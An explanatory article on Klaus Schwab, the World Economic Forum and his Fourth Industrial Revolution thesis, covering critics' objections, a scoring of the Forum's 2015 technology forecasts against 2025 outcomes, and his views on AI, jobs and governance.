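# Klaus Schwab, the Fourth Industrial Revolution and his 2025 exit from the World Economic Forum

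## Schwab, the World Economic Forum and what he meant by a Fourth Industrial Revolution

Klaus Schwab is a German engineer and economist, born in 1938, who founded the World Economic Forum in 1971 and chaired it until April 2025. The Forum is a Swiss non-profit foundation, best known for the meeting it holds most Januaries in the Alpine resort of Davos, where heads of government, company chiefs and academics gather for up to five days. In January 2016 Schwab published *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, a short book arguing that a group of new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), had started a new industrial era.

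### The Forum and its founder

According to *A Partner in Shaping History*, the World Economic Forum's chronicle of its first fifty years, Schwab took master's degrees and doctorates in both engineering and economic and social sciences, then a master's in public administration at Harvard. The Economist's *Can the World Economic Forum keep its mojo?* also gives him five degrees. Before teaching, he worked for the German machine-building association and sat on the managing board of Escher Wyss, a Swiss industrial group. He lectured on business policy at the University of Geneva from 1972 to 2003. Swissinfo's *Economic forum* describes his Geneva post as a professorship in business administration.

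Schwab held the first Davos meeting before he became a professor. It ran from 24 January to 7 February 1971 as the European Management Symposium, and he organised it at his own financial risk. Matthew Allen of Swissinfo puts attendance at 444, mostly from western European businesses, while the Forum's chronicle gives about 450 participants from 31 countries. They came to hear American business professors explain the latest management methods and to meet people from outside their own companies. The fees left a surplus of 25,000 Swiss francs, which Schwab used to endow a foundation, the European Management Forum. Its deed dates from 29 January, during the meeting, and it entered the trade register on 8 February. In March the Swiss interior ministry put the foundation under federal supervision because its purpose was international, and required its board to submit a yearly report and accounts.

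Schwab set out the thinking behind the meetings in a book on management in mechanical engineering, also published in 1971. He argued that a company's managers are trustees for everyone with a stake in it: owners, customers, suppliers, staff, the state and the communities where it operates. He called these people *Interessenten* in German, which became "stakeholders" in English. At the third Davos meeting, in 1973, participants drafted a code of ethics based on this idea and approved it unanimously. The code is now known as the Davos Manifesto.

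Under the code, managers must serve clients, shareholders, employees and society, and harmonise their interests. Clients should get the best value. Shareholders should earn more than government bonds pay, to compensate them for risk. Employees should have continuity of work and rising real incomes, and towards society management must act as "a trustee of the material universe for future generations". Profit comes last, as the necessary means to everything else. The code does not rank the four groups or set a rule for conflicts between their interests, so managers must use their own judgement to harmonise them.

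Schwab later applied the same approach to technology. In the 2016 book he says governments, business, academia and civil society share responsibility for understanding and steering new technologies. The full title of his *Davos Manifesto 2020*, the successor to the 1973 code, links the two ideas by referring to the purpose of a company "in the Fourth Industrial Revolution".

The European Management Forum became the World Economic Forum in 1987. By then its membership had spread well beyond Europe, and economic policy had become its main concern. In 1989 more than half its members came from outside Europe. Today about 1,000 large companies fund it through their fees.

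Those companies are members, and a foundation has no shareholders, so authority lies with the Board of Trustees, roughly thirty people from business, politics, academia and civil society. The chair leads that board, while the president and CEO heads the managing board, which runs the staff and programmes from day to day. When the book came out, Schwab was founder and executive chairman, a title that combined the two roles. In April 2025 he resigned as chair and left the Board of Trustees.

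### The four revolutions

Schwab's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016) uses "revolution" to mean abrupt and radical change, which happens when new technologies and new ways of seeing the world alter economic systems and social structures. He allows that even abrupt change may take years to unfold. He starts his history with the move from foraging to farming, about 10,000 years ago, and then counts four industrial revolutions.

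| Revolution | Dates Schwab gives | Driving technologies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | About 1760 to around 1840 | Steam engine, railways | Mechanical production |
| Second | Late 19th century into the early 20th | Electricity, assembly line | Mass production |
| Third | From the 1960s | Semiconductors, mainframes, personal computers, the internet | Digital computing |
| Fourth | From "the turn of this century" | Mobile internet, small cheap sensors, AI and machine learning | Fusion of physical, digital and biological technologies |

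The last date is the least precise. Schwab ties it to no particular invention or event, and although he puts the start around 2000, he writes in 2016 that the world is still "at the beginning" of the change. The earlier dates also vary a little between sources. Schwab's *The 4th Industrial Revolution* (2016), General Electric's reprint of an essay that preceded the book, dates the digital revolution from the middle of the twentieth century. *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, a 2019 article by Forum staff members Philbeck and Davis that shares the book's title, confines the second revolution to 1867–1914 and starts the third after the Second World War. These differences do not invalidate the scheme, but they show that its periods are approximate.

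Schwab argues that the fourth industrial revolution is separate from the third because of its speed, its breadth and depth, and its effect on whole systems. Economists and historians dispute this, and Schwab acknowledges that some academics see developments such as better phones and cheaper sensors as a continuation of the third. The core of his definition is the "fusion of these technologies and their interaction" across three domains, which he also uses to group the technologies he lists.

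The physical cluster consists of autonomous vehicles, 3D printing, advanced robotics and new materials. One of these materials is graphene, a form of carbon that Schwab describes as about 200 times stronger than steel. At the time, a flake a micrometre across cost more than $1,000.

The main technology in the digital cluster is the internet of things, everyday objects with sensors and a network connection. A company can, for instance, track a pallet through the whole supply chain by attaching a radio tag to it. Schwab also includes the blockchain, a shared ledger that a network of computers checks collectively, and platforms such as Uber that match buyers with sellers.

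Schwab's biological cluster is mostly about genetics. The Human Genome Project took more than ten years and cost $2.7 billion. By 2016, Schwab notes, a laboratory could sequence a genome in hours for under $1,000. He then discusses synthetic biology, which involves writing DNA, and the editing of DNA in living cells.

Bioprinting is Schwab's clearest example of fusion. It combines 3D printing, from the physical cluster, with gene editing, from the biological cluster, to make living tissue for repair and transplant. Researchers had already printed skin, bone, heart and vascular tissue when he wrote.

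AI comes first in the list of ten fields in the book's introduction, ahead of robotics, nanotechnology and quantum computing, and AI and machine learning together are one of the three features by which Schwab identifies the new era. Yet none of the clusters has a heading for AI, which appears under other entries. Drones and driverless cars improve as sensors and AI improve. In the biological cluster, IBM's Watson system compares a cancer patient's scans and genetic data with the medical literature and recommends treatments. Schwab writes that advanced robots "would not exist without artificial intelligence", and AI in turn depends largely on computing power.

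Together, these remarks describe a chain in which computing power supports AI and AI supports much of the rest, but Schwab does not build the book around that chain. Of the 23 technological shifts described in the appendix, two are about AI, covering decision-making and white-collar jobs, and three are about 3D printing. This balance may surprise readers after several years in which AI has crowded out most other talk of technology. In 2016 Schwab was writing about a convergence of many fields, and AI was an important one among them.

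The digital cluster is also more fundamental than the three-part scheme suggests. Schwab himself says that every innovation on the list relies on digital power; gene sequencing, for example, could not happen without progress in computing and data analysis. Philbeck and Davis accept this and propose the word "epi-digital" for the fourth revolution, meaning a layer of new technologies that rests on digital foundations already in place.

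### Industry 4.0 and the second machine age

Schwab cites two other names for the same period that are easily confused with his own. The first is Industry 4.0, or *Industrie 4.0*, a term that dates from the 2011 Hannover Fair, a German industrial trade show. It refers to "smart factories", in which machines, products and computer systems exchange data and adjust production continuously, so that a plant can make customised goods without stopping to retool. acatech, the German academy of engineering, defines it as a system in which supply, manufacturing, maintenance, delivery and customer service are connected through the internet, and rigid supply chains become flexible networks.

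Germany's Industrie 4.0 was a national industrial policy. According to acatech's *Industrie 4.0*, Siegfried Dais of Bosch and Henning Kagermann of acatech chaired the working group behind it. The group's final report, *Recommendations for implementing the strategic initiative INDUSTRIE 4.0* (acatech, 2013), starts from Germany's strength in manufacturing equipment. Schwab treats smart factories as one part of a much wider change that also includes gene sequencing, renewable energy and quantum computing. Philbeck and Davis likewise limit Industry 4.0 to digital technology in production and take the Fourth Industrial Revolution to concern economic, political and social systems as a whole.

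The difference is therefore in scope more than vocabulary, because the Germans were already using Schwab's phrase. *Deutschlands Zukunft als Produktionsstandort sichern* (2012), a set of recommendations, uses the words "vierte industrielle Revolution" and presents the internet of things as German industry's chance to lead such a revolution. In *Stellungnahme zum Fachgespräch zum Thema Industrie 4.0* (2015), a statement to the German parliament dated 27 November, the academy acatech wrote that the fourth industrial revolution was at the threshold. Schwab published his first essay on the subject fifteen days later.

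The "second machine age" comes from Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who gave their 2014 book that title. They count two ages rather than Schwab's four revolutions. In the first, steam engines and their successors multiplied muscle power; in the second, computers do something similar for mental work. Schwab borrows a good deal from them, including the claim that digital technologies have reached the point where their effects will arrive with "full force". He also draws a similar contrast, describing a shift from muscle power to mechanical power to "enhanced cognitive power". But their book attributes the change to digital technology, while Schwab includes genetics and new materials because he defines the fourth revolution by the fusion of these fields.

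### Who used the phrase first

The term "fourth industrial revolution" predates Schwab's use of it, although the World Economic Forum's *Davos and beyond* (2019), a timeline on its website, credits him with coining it. A Slate article from the week after Davos 2016 traces the term to 1940, when Albert Carr's *America's Last Chance* described modern communications as the possible start of such a revolution. Other writers applied it to atomic energy and supersonic flight in 1948, to electronics in 1955 and to computers in the 1970s. In 1984 a writer credited the economic historian Walt Rostow with using it for the information revolution.

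Before Schwab, others had described electronics, computers and information technology as the fourth industrial revolution. Schwab counts them as part of the third. The Forum's longer chronicle more accurately says that his book "popularized" the term.

His own use of the term built up over a few months. In September 2015 the Forum published a survey of technology executives and experts about coming shifts, which he later used in his book. In October the Forum's expert councils met in Abu Dhabi, with the Fourth Industrial Revolution as a main subject. Schwab wrote the book in the last three months of that year with help from the Forum's staff and experts, so he calls it "crowd-sourced". His essay version, *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2015), appeared in the journal *Foreign Affairs* on 12 December. The book followed on 15 January 2016. The World Economic Forum's press release, *Shaping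 the Fourth Industrial Revolution to Benefit All* (2016), presented it together with that month's Davos meeting, whose theme was "Mastering the Fourth Industrial Revolution".

The Forum made the phrase the theme of its 2016 summer meeting in China, and that October it announced a Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in San Francisco. Publishers brought out the book in more than 30 languages. By 2018 India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was promising that his country had missed the earlier industrial revolutions but would not miss the fourth. Schwab (2019), in *Foreword*, quotes the speech as a sign of how widely the idea had spread.

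The Fourth Industrial Revolution is therefore a programme as well as a description. Schwab said he wanted the book to inspire cooperation between governments and companies, and to provide a framework for the Forum's future work. Philbeck and Davis concede that neither the term nor the concept is "especially academic in nature". They call it a tool for driving collective action, and leave it to historians and anthropologists to decide how to classify the period.

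## Is there a fourth industrial revolution? The argument and its 2025 forecasts tested

Unlike Philbeck and Davis, Schwab did not leave the classification to historians. In the book's introduction he answers those who see only a longer third revolution with three reasons for counting a fourth:

1. Velocity: earlier revolutions moved at a linear pace and this one moves at an exponential pace, because the world is closely connected and each technology helps to produce the next.
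2. Breadth and depth: many technologies combine, and together they change economies, businesses, societies and even people's sense of who they are.
3. Systems impact: entire systems change, across and within countries, companies and industries.

Each of these has to be true of the years since about 2000 and untrue, or much less true, of the decades before, because a feature that the digital revolution already had cannot mark its end. Schwab mostly tries to show that change is fast, wide and deep. His critics mostly accept that but dispute whether any of it is new.

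### Velocity

Elizabeth Garbee, whose Slate article traced the phrase to 1940, also objected to the word "exponential". Anything that grows by a constant percentage grows exponentially, however small the percentage, so the word doesn't indicate how fast something is growing.

Schwab's own chapter on growth describes an "extreme scenario" of stagnation in which world GDP grows by only 2% a year and takes 36 years to double. Even this growth is exponential, since GDP after *t* years is 1.02^*t* times its starting level, or about 2 times after 36 years, 4 times after 72 and 8 times after 108. In the years before the 2008 crisis, the world economy grew by about 5% a year, enough to double every 14 or 15 years. Both curves are exponential, and the important difference between them is the doubling time.

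Schwab's premise therefore needs restating, and he would have to show that doubling times are shorter now than in earlier revolutions. That may well be true of some technologies. But growth in the earlier revolutions was not linear either. Moll (2022), in *Debunking the Myth of the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, cites a thirty-fold rise in British textile exports between the 1780s and about 1815. Over 30 to 35 years, that is growth of 10 to 12% a year, or a doubling every six or seven years.

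Schwab's main historical comparison is between the spindle, which took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, and the internet, which spread around the world in less than a decade. But his own scheme places the internet in the third revolution, so the comparison shows at most that the third moved faster than the first. He adds that 4 billion people still had no internet access. His smartphone example is better because it falls within the period he is describing. Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, and by the end of 2015 there were 2 billion smartphones.

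The productivity figures, which Schwab reports candidly, are harder to reconcile with the claim that technology is accelerating. US labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year between 1947 and 1983 but by only 1.3% a year between 2007 and 2014. Output per hour doubles in about 25 years at the first rate and in about 54 at the second. Growth in total-factor productivity, the measure economists most often associate with technology, slowed from 1.4% to 0.5% a year.

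Schwab replies that official statistics miss the value of free or very cheap digital services, such as the time an app saves someone looking for a taxi. This is plausible, but statisticians also missed some of the value of earlier inventions, so the reply only works if the undercount has grown enough to hide a real acceleration. He also argues that the gains of the third revolution are fading while those of the fourth have yet to arrive. That may be right, but it makes his claim about velocity a prediction rather than an observation about 2016, so it needs evidence from later years.

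### Breadth, and whether the third revolution had ended

The economic writer Jeremy Rifkin had published *The Third Industrial Revolution* in 2011, so he had a rival scheme to defend. His reply to Schwab, *The 2016 World Economic Forum Misfires With Its Fourth Industrial Revolution Theme* (Rifkin, 2016), came out around the time of that year's Davos meeting. Rifkin agrees with most of Schwab's description of what technology is doing and rejects only the claim that it amounts to a fourth revolution.

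He argues that digital systems convert sounds, images, physical processes and biological material into information, which networks can then combine. On this view, blurring the boundaries between the physical, digital and biological is inherent to digital technology and had been happening for decades, so Schwab's fusion would be a late stage of the third revolution.

Rifkin's own test for a new revolution is whether communication, energy and transport change together. The first revolution combined steam printing and the telegraph with coal and railways. The second combined the telephone and broadcasting with centralised electricity, cheap oil and motor vehicles. The third combines the internet with digitally managed renewable energy and GPS-guided, eventually driverless, transport. By this test the third was still under way in 2016, and Rifkin expected the transition to take thirty to forty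 years.

Schwab's three reasons are also his advance reply to this objection, so he cannot rely on breadth alone. If digital technology has always combined fields, he must argue that the combination has become much faster or more far-reaching. Rifkin anticipates this reply, arguing that velocity, scope and systems impact had been features of computing for at least twenty-five years, and that nobody would have renamed the first industrial revolution halfway through because steam power was spreading quickly.

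The objection is strongest against the digital cluster and weaker against the biological one. Rifkin lists gene splicing and synthetic biology as digital technologies, but editing a gene is a chemical intervention in a living cell. Computers make it far easier to decide what to edit, but the edit itself is not a form of computing. A defender of Schwab could use biology to argue for a separate revolution. Schwab does not, and instead concedes that every innovation on his list depends on digital power.

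### Systems impact and Moll's test

Ian Moll, an education and technology researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, counts a period as an industrial revolution only if its economy, society and politics change as fundamentally as its technology. He bases this test on the first industrial revolution. Between about 1760 and 1850, Britain moved from cottage production to factories, merchants became a ruling industrial class, rural people became urban wage workers, and colonial trade and slave-grown cotton linked the whole system. Moll argues that demand for goods drove the inventions at least as much as the inventions drove the other changes.

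Moll accepts a second industrial revolution from 1865 to 1914 and a third from 1969 to the present, and finds none in the half-century between them. He rejects a fourth because he thinks the social changes Schwab describes continue trends that began under the third. Moll's *A New Ideology* (2022) gives the example of mid-skill jobs in industrialised countries, which fell from 42% of the total in 2000 to 32%. He traces this decline to the automation of factories and offices that began in the 1980s.

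As his own evidence for systems impact, Schwab compares the largest companies in Detroit and Silicon Valley. In 1990 the three largest in Detroit had revenues of $250 billion and 1.2 million employees. In 2014 the three largest in Silicon Valley had revenues of $247 billion and 137,000 employees. Revenue per employee was nearly nine times higher, before adjusting for inflation. The comparison shows that the leading companies of two industries were built very differently, but not that society as a whole had changed, and the Silicon Valley companies were products of the computer age.

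Moll's argument about technology is less convincing. He argues that AI, robotics, machine learning and the internet of things are not new because their roots go back to the 1950s and 1960s, and the basics of the neural networks behind image recognition to the 1980s. But a technology can exist for decades before it has much effect. Moll himself writes that Watt's engine of 1781 was a new type of an existing machine, so if early origins ruled out a later revolution, they would also count against the first industrial revolution.

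Moll also calls the Fourth Industrial Revolution an ideology that serves global economic and political elites, whose position is under threat because the existing digital order is in trouble. Announcing a bold new era rallies support better than asking people to repair the old one. Chris Barton, then a doctoral student at Arizona State University, makes a related argument in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Will Not Bring the Future We Want* (Technology and Society, 2021). He finds the reasoning circular, since it assumes the technologies are revolutionary because the age is, then uses them as proof that the age is revolutionary. His example is ride-sharing, which Schwab praises for providing transport without car ownership, although buses have long done the same.

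Who benefits from an idea does not settle whether it is true, so Moll needs his historical test for that. Still, Schwab's book gives the political charge some support. He writes that the world lacks a "consistent, positive and common narrative" about the revolution, and that it needs one partly to avoid a popular backlash. He is also inconsistent on the point that bothers Barton most. In the introduction he denies that technology is an outside force beyond human control, but in the first chapter he says momentous change is coming, "inevitably so".

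### What recent AI changes in the argument

AI has changed a great deal since these exchanges. In 2016, Schwab's examples of its progress included Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and ConceptNet 4, a program that did better than most four-year-olds on an IQ test. AI systems in 2026 write software, prove theorems and work through long tasks with little supervision.

That is a serious problem for Moll's claim that nothing on Schwab's list is groundbreaking. The methods descend from older ones, but their capabilities are new. Rifkin allowed in 2016 that a technology as powerful and far-reaching as digitisation might one day deserve the label "fourth", and AI is now the obvious candidate.

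This only partly supports Schwab's case. If AI justifies the label, the revolution is driven by one technology and began when AI became widely capable, well after the turn of the century. Schwab dated it to around 2000 and defined it by the fusion of many fields, so a historian could accept an AI revolution and reject his version. Advances in AI cannot affect Garbee's point about exponential growth, which is arithmetic. Moll's social test also still applies, because more capable machines do not by themselves amount to a transformed society. Evidence of such a change would have to come from how people work, earn and govern themselves.

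### The 2015 survey

The book's dated forecasts are easier to check. They come from the World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015), which reports a survey that one of the Forum's expert councils launched in March 2015. The council drew up 21 tipping points and asked executives and experts from the information and communications technology sector when each would arrive. Respondents could choose a range of years, from "it has already happened" to "20+ years", or answer "never". The council received 816 responses.

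It reported an average year for each tipping point, from 2018 for free unlimited data storage to 2027 for blockchain, and a table of the share of respondents who expected each one within ten years, by 2025. The council left everyone who had answered "never" out of the averages, since the alternative was to assign them an arbitrary figure such as 50 years. The choice is defensible, but it means that each average describes only the respondents who believed the event would happen.

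The two measures can differ widely, as they did for an AI machine on a corporate board. Only 45.2% of respondents expected this by 2025, and 30.5% said it would never happen, the highest "never" figure in the survey. The average date of 2026 therefore makes the forecast sound more confident than it was.

Schwab simplified these results. He writes that the 21 tipping points "are all expected to occur in the next 10 years", although fewer than half the respondents expected the AI board member in that time. Four of the average dates also fell after 2025: driverless cars, cities without traffic lights and the AI board member in 2026, and blockchain in 2027. The shares for all 21 add up to a little over 16, so the average respondent expected about 16 of them by 2025. The book's table prints the individual percentages, so a careful reader could see the difference. In its description of the Penguin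 edition, the publisher went further, telling buyers that Forum data "predicts" a transplanted 3D-printed liver and 10% driverless cars by 2025.

### Seven forecasts scored

The table takes seven of the 21 and scores them at the end of 2025. The percentages and dates are the World Economic Forum's.

| Forecast | Expected it by 2025 | Answered "never" | Average date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
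| First AI machine on a corporate board | 45.2% | 30.5% | 2026 | Met |
| 10% of world GDP stored on blockchain | 57.9% | 20.4% | 2027 | Missed |
| 30% of corporate audits performed by AI | 75.4% | 5.1% | 2025 | Impossible to judge |
| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | 76.4% | 5.0% | 2024 | Missed |
| Driverless cars as 10% of cars on US roads | 78.2% | 1.0% | 2026 | Missed |
| 90% of people with regular internet access | 78.8% | 5.7% | 2024 | Missed |
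| First robotic pharmacist in the US | 86.5% | 3.2% | 2021 | Impossible to judge |

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, had an AI board member three months before the forecast's deadline. Its announcement of 2 October, *First in the Region* (2025), describes the system, SKAI, as a "digital independent member" of the board. SKAI draws on regulatory documents and the board's decisions since 2008. *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reports that it can vote on strategic, financial and governance matters. SKAI attended its first board meeting that October, chaired by the prime minister (Samruk-Kazyna, *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, 2025).

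Fergana News asked whether the appointment was a publicity stunt, a fair question because nobody outside the boardroom can see how the system influences decisions. But the forecast only required a machine on a board, and it may have come true before the survey. Schwab mentions in his appendix that Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment fund, had appointed an algorithm called VITAL to its board. The forecast is met either way, though one or two appointments fall far short of the Forum's definition of a tipping point as a shift reaching mainstream society.

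Driverless cars are the clearest miss. Americans own more than 250 million cars and light trucks, so the forecast share of 10% would be over 25 million vehicles. At the end of 2025 there were a few thousand driverless taxis on US roads, in a small number of cities. Cars that steer themselves while a driver supervises are far more common but are not driverless. Only 1% of respondents had said driverless cars would never reach 10%, the lowest "never" figure in the survey.

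Internet access came closer to its forecast, which was 90% of the world's population by 2025. In 2015 the Forum put the connected share at 43%, so the forecast required a rise of 47 percentage points. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that tracks internet access, estimates that the share had reached about three-quarters by 2025, a rise of around 30 points.

The blockchain forecast is oddly worded, because GDP measures a year's output and a blockchain records assets. The Forum compared them anyway, dividing bitcoin's total value, which it put at $20 billion, by world GDP of $80 trillion to get 0.025%. On the same basis, the forecast 10% would be $8 trillion, even with no growth in GDP. All cryptocurrencies together were worth a little over $4 trillion at their 2025 peak, which was roughly 200 times the survey's figure for bitcoin but only about half of the $8 trillion.

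No surgeon had reported transplanting a 3D-printed liver into a patient by the end of 2025. Researchers can print small pieces of liver tissue, but a whole organ also needs a working network of blood vessels, and keeping thick printed tissue alive is much harder than shaping it.

The remaining two forecasts depend on terms the survey did not define. American hospitals had machines that picked and packed medicines well before 2015. If those count as robotic pharmacists, the event had already happened when 86.5% of respondents predicted it. If the term means a machine that takes over a pharmacist's professional responsibility, it had not happened by 2025. "Performed by AI" is just as unclear for audits. Many auditors use AI to search accounts for unusual entries, but humans still sign the opinion, and there is no agreed way to measure how much of the work each does.

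### What the score means for velocity

One forecast was met, four were missed and two cannot be judged. If the survey's percentages are treated as rough probabilities, respondents expected between three and four of the five that can be judged to be met. They also misjudged which were most likely, since the forecast that drew the most "never" answers came true and the one that drew the fewest missed by a factor of thousands.

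For an AI to join a board, only one organisation had to appoint it. Driverless cars and internet access depended on millions or billions of people buying, building or connecting something, and the liver depended on solving a hard biological problem. Rapid progress in chips and software did not speed these up as much as people in the technology industry expected. This counts against the velocity premise as Schwab uses it, since he says new technologies are spreading through society faster than ever, as well as improving faster. The respondents may also have been inclined to be optimistic about their own sector. The council's chair, Victoria Espinel, ran BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies.

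Change can be historically fast even when it falls short of a forecast. Connecting another 30% of humanity to the internet in ten years is quick compared with the spread of electricity, which Schwab says 17% of the world still lacked more than a century after the second revolution began. A proper test of velocity would compare adoption rates across all four periods, but the survey has no data on the first three.

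The seven items are also not a random sample of the 21, and a different seven might score better. None of the 21 concerns software that can hold a conversation or write an essay, which was probably the change in computing that most people noticed in the following decade. Elsewhere in the book, Schwab did quote a prediction by Kristian Hammond, co-founder of the automated-writing company Narrative Science, that algorithms could be generating 90% of news by the mid-2020s. A scorecard based on the survey leaves out technologies that moved faster than the experts imagined, because the experts did not think to ask about them.

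## What Schwab has said about AI's promise and risks

While the survey collected other people's guesses, Schwab gives his own expectations in the main chapters of the book, and few of them have dates. He seldom discusses AI separately there. Most of what he writes about growth, jobs and weapons concerns the whole group of technologies, in which AI automates some of the thinking.

### Productivity

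Schwab calls himself a "pragmatic optimist". He accepts that productivity growth was poor in 2016 and gives three reasons to expect better. New technology could bring the unmet needs of two billion people into the world economy, which would add demand. It could make cutting pollution profitable, as cheaper renewable energy was starting to do. And the leaders he met told him they were struggling to reorganise around digital tools, so most of the efficiency gains were still to come.

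A reviewer for the International Monetary Fund's magazine (IMF, 2016) objected that Schwab leaves out the work of the economist Robert Gordon, whose data show US productivity growth slowing since 1970, apart from a short internet boom in the 1990s. The reviewer also pointed out that Schwab's evidence for a delayed payoff came from his Forum contacts. Still, the third reason has a historical precedent. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because their owners first had to rearrange the work.

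Ten years later, the productivity surge has not clearly arrived. In the World Economic Forum's *Beyond the AI pilot* (2026), Muhammad Sohail, a lecturer in Vilnius, writes that AI adoption has risen sharply while labour productivity across whole firms remains largely flat outside a few sectors. He attributes this to companies buying software without redesigning the work around it, which is very close to what Schwab's contacts told him in 2015. The explanation may be right both times, but if it can account for a missing surge in both 2016 and 2026, nobody can test the prediction unless it has a deadline.

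### Jobs

Schwab says technology has two opposing effects on employment. In the destruction effect, automation replaces workers, who become unemployed or have to use their skills elsewhere. In the capitalization effect, growing demand for new goods and services creates new occupations, companies and industries. The overall result for employment depends on which effect is larger and how long the capitalization effect takes to catch up.

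Schwab cites American farming as a reassuring example. Agriculture employed 90% of the US workforce at the start of the nineteenth century and employs less than 2% now, and the change caused little lasting unemployment. As worrying evidence, he notes that only 0.5% of the US workforce was employed in industries that had not existed in 2000, compared with 8% of new jobs in the 1980s and 4.5% in the 1990s. As he states them, the 0.5% figure is a share of all workers and the other two are shares of new jobs, so they aren't directly comparable.

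Schwab's best-known number is that about 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. It comes from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, who in 2013 ranked 702 occupations by their probability of automation, from 0 to 1. They judged 70 occupations by hand, then trained a statistical model to score the rest from official descriptions of what each job requires. Occupations that scored above 0.7 counted as high risk.

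The score concerns what computers could technically do, "perhaps over the next decade or two". Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many jobs would disappear, which also depends on wages, regulation and whether customers accept a machine. Schwab repeats their time frame but adds that the research points to faster and broader job destruction than in earlier industrial revolutions, which makes their figure sound more like a forecast. That figure also depends on the method used. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, writing for the OECD, accounted for differences in the tasks done by people with the same job title and found that only about 9% of jobs were highly automatable.

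Schwab expects the new technologies to enhance human labour and thinking "in the vast majority of cases", though he gives no figures. He rejects a "man-versus-machine dilemma" and doesn't conclude that nearly half of workers will lose their jobs. This is compatible with the 47% estimate only if most high-risk occupations change rather than disappear. Total employment has so far been consistent with his view. US employers had over 20 million more people on their payrolls in 2025 than in 2013, though population growth and recovery from the financial crisis explain much of that.

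His prediction about which work is safest has held up less well. He expected jobs to be at low risk if they need social and creative skills, especially making decisions under uncertainty and developing new ideas. In 2025, Microsoft researchers matched 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant to the tasks of different occupations. They found that AI was most applicable to the work of interpreters and translators, and writers also ranked near the top. Nursing assistants and the technicians who draw blood, whose work is social but also physical, were among the least affected. Schwab had warned, however, that the safety of creative work "may not last" because software was already writing news stories.

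AI can help with a job without destroying it, and the Microsoft researchers did not measure employment. Erik Brynjolfsson, whose work on the second machine age Schwab had used, measured it with two Stanford colleagues in 2025. In US payroll records since late 2022, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations did not show this fall. One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing beginners, and the researchers allowed for shocks that hit whole firms, but it remains a correlation. Experts still debate the timing and scale of AI's disruption of work, according to Jyotishi (2026) in *To build an AI-ready workforce, look beyond traditional universities*.

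### Who gains

Schwab expects consumers to benefit but many workers to lose out. Apps make it cheap to book a flight or watch a film, while companies replace labour with equipment that keeps getting cheaper. Labour's share of GDP had already fallen in most developed countries, and he attributes half the fall to the declining relative price of investment goods. He says the gains go to "the innovators, the investors, and the shareholders".

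Schwab thinks digital platforms concentrate the gains further. A platform becomes more useful as more buyers and sellers join, and serving an extra user costs it almost nothing, so a few platforms come to dominate their markets. Customers get lower prices and more convenience, but value and power collect in a few hands. Schwab proposes openness and opportunities for "collaborative innovation", a vague remedy for an effect he considers so strong.

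In the book, and in the essay that GE reprinted, Schwab also predicts that talent will matter more than capital as a factor of production. This fits awkwardly with his previous claim. If skilled people are the scarce resource, they should be able to bargain for more, and labour's total share need not fall even as the gap between workers widens. Schwab partly avoids the problem by counting innovators as providers of "intellectual capital". He later adds that people who can offer only "ordinary capital" will lose out along with the low-skilled.

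The long-run fall in labour's share of income in the United States is consistent with his view. AI cannot have caused most of it, because the decline began around 2000, well before companies used AI widely. Economists have also blamed offshoring, weaker unions and the market power of large companies. AI may now be adding to the trend, but the aggregate share cannot show by how much.

Schwab also worries about poor countries. Many have grown by making goods with cheap labour, and if robots bring that manufacturing back to rich countries, this route to development could close.

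### Weapons, ethics and control

Schwab thought people outside governments and the defence industry talked too little about security. He predicted that almost any conflict between advanced opponents would include cyberattacks. He thought these would lower the threshold of war because attackers can reach anything connected to a network, from military systems to power grids. A victim may not know who attacked, or even that an attack took place. He also described autonomous weapons that could use AI to choose and fire on targets without a human decision. His example was Samsung's SGR-A1, an armed robot on the border between the two Koreas. Human operators controlled it at the time, but he thought it could be programmed to engage people independently.

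Schwab's larger argument is that drones, engineered viruses and cyberweapons could give small groups the means to do great harm. He says nuclear deterrence worked because only a few states could destroy each other and their power was roughly balanced, but threats of retaliation work badly against many attackers with different aims. He calls for binding international rules as well as ethical standards that developers set for themselves. Because he expects regulators to lag behind the technology, he suggests that companies and other non-state actors may have to take the lead. He does not explain why companies that profit from a technology would restrain it.

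Schwab writes about identity mostly in questions. He asks whether a patient would choose a robot doctor with a near-perfect diagnostic record over a human doctor who has known them for years. He also asks how free people would feel to act differently if software can predict what they will do, and whether they might begin to act like robots themselves.

Schwab comes closest to the problem of controlling AI in the same chapter, where he quotes Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, who wrote that AI's long-term impact depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". He then immediately discusses OpenAI, at the time a new non-profit with $1 billion in pledges, as an example of technology empowering individuals. This addresses who should have AI, but not the scientists' question of whether anyone can control it. When Schwab himself warns of "loss-of-control over what matters", he means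 that events are overtaking governments and regulators.

The appendix lists AI's likely effects in more detail. Under shift 13, on AI in decision-making, the hoped-for benefits include less biased decisions and medical advances. The harms include unclear legal responsibility and systems "becoming incomprehensible". The last harm listed is "Existential threat to humanity", with no explanation. Under shift 14, on white-collar jobs, the benefits include lower costs and easier entry for start-ups, and the harms include job losses and uncertain liability. This section repeats the Oxford estimate and cites a magazine report that IBM's Watson had diagnosed lung cancer correctly 90% of the time in some tests, compared with 50% for humans. IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson health business in 2022.

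In the book, Schwab recommends "agile governance", meaning rules that officials revise continuously with help from business and civil society. He describes two regulatory traditions, one that allows whatever the law does not forbid and one that forbids whatever the law does not allow. He wants governments to blend them but doesn't say which should apply to AI, so he leaves open whether developers would need permission before releasing a system.

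### From the 2018 book to the Intelligent Age

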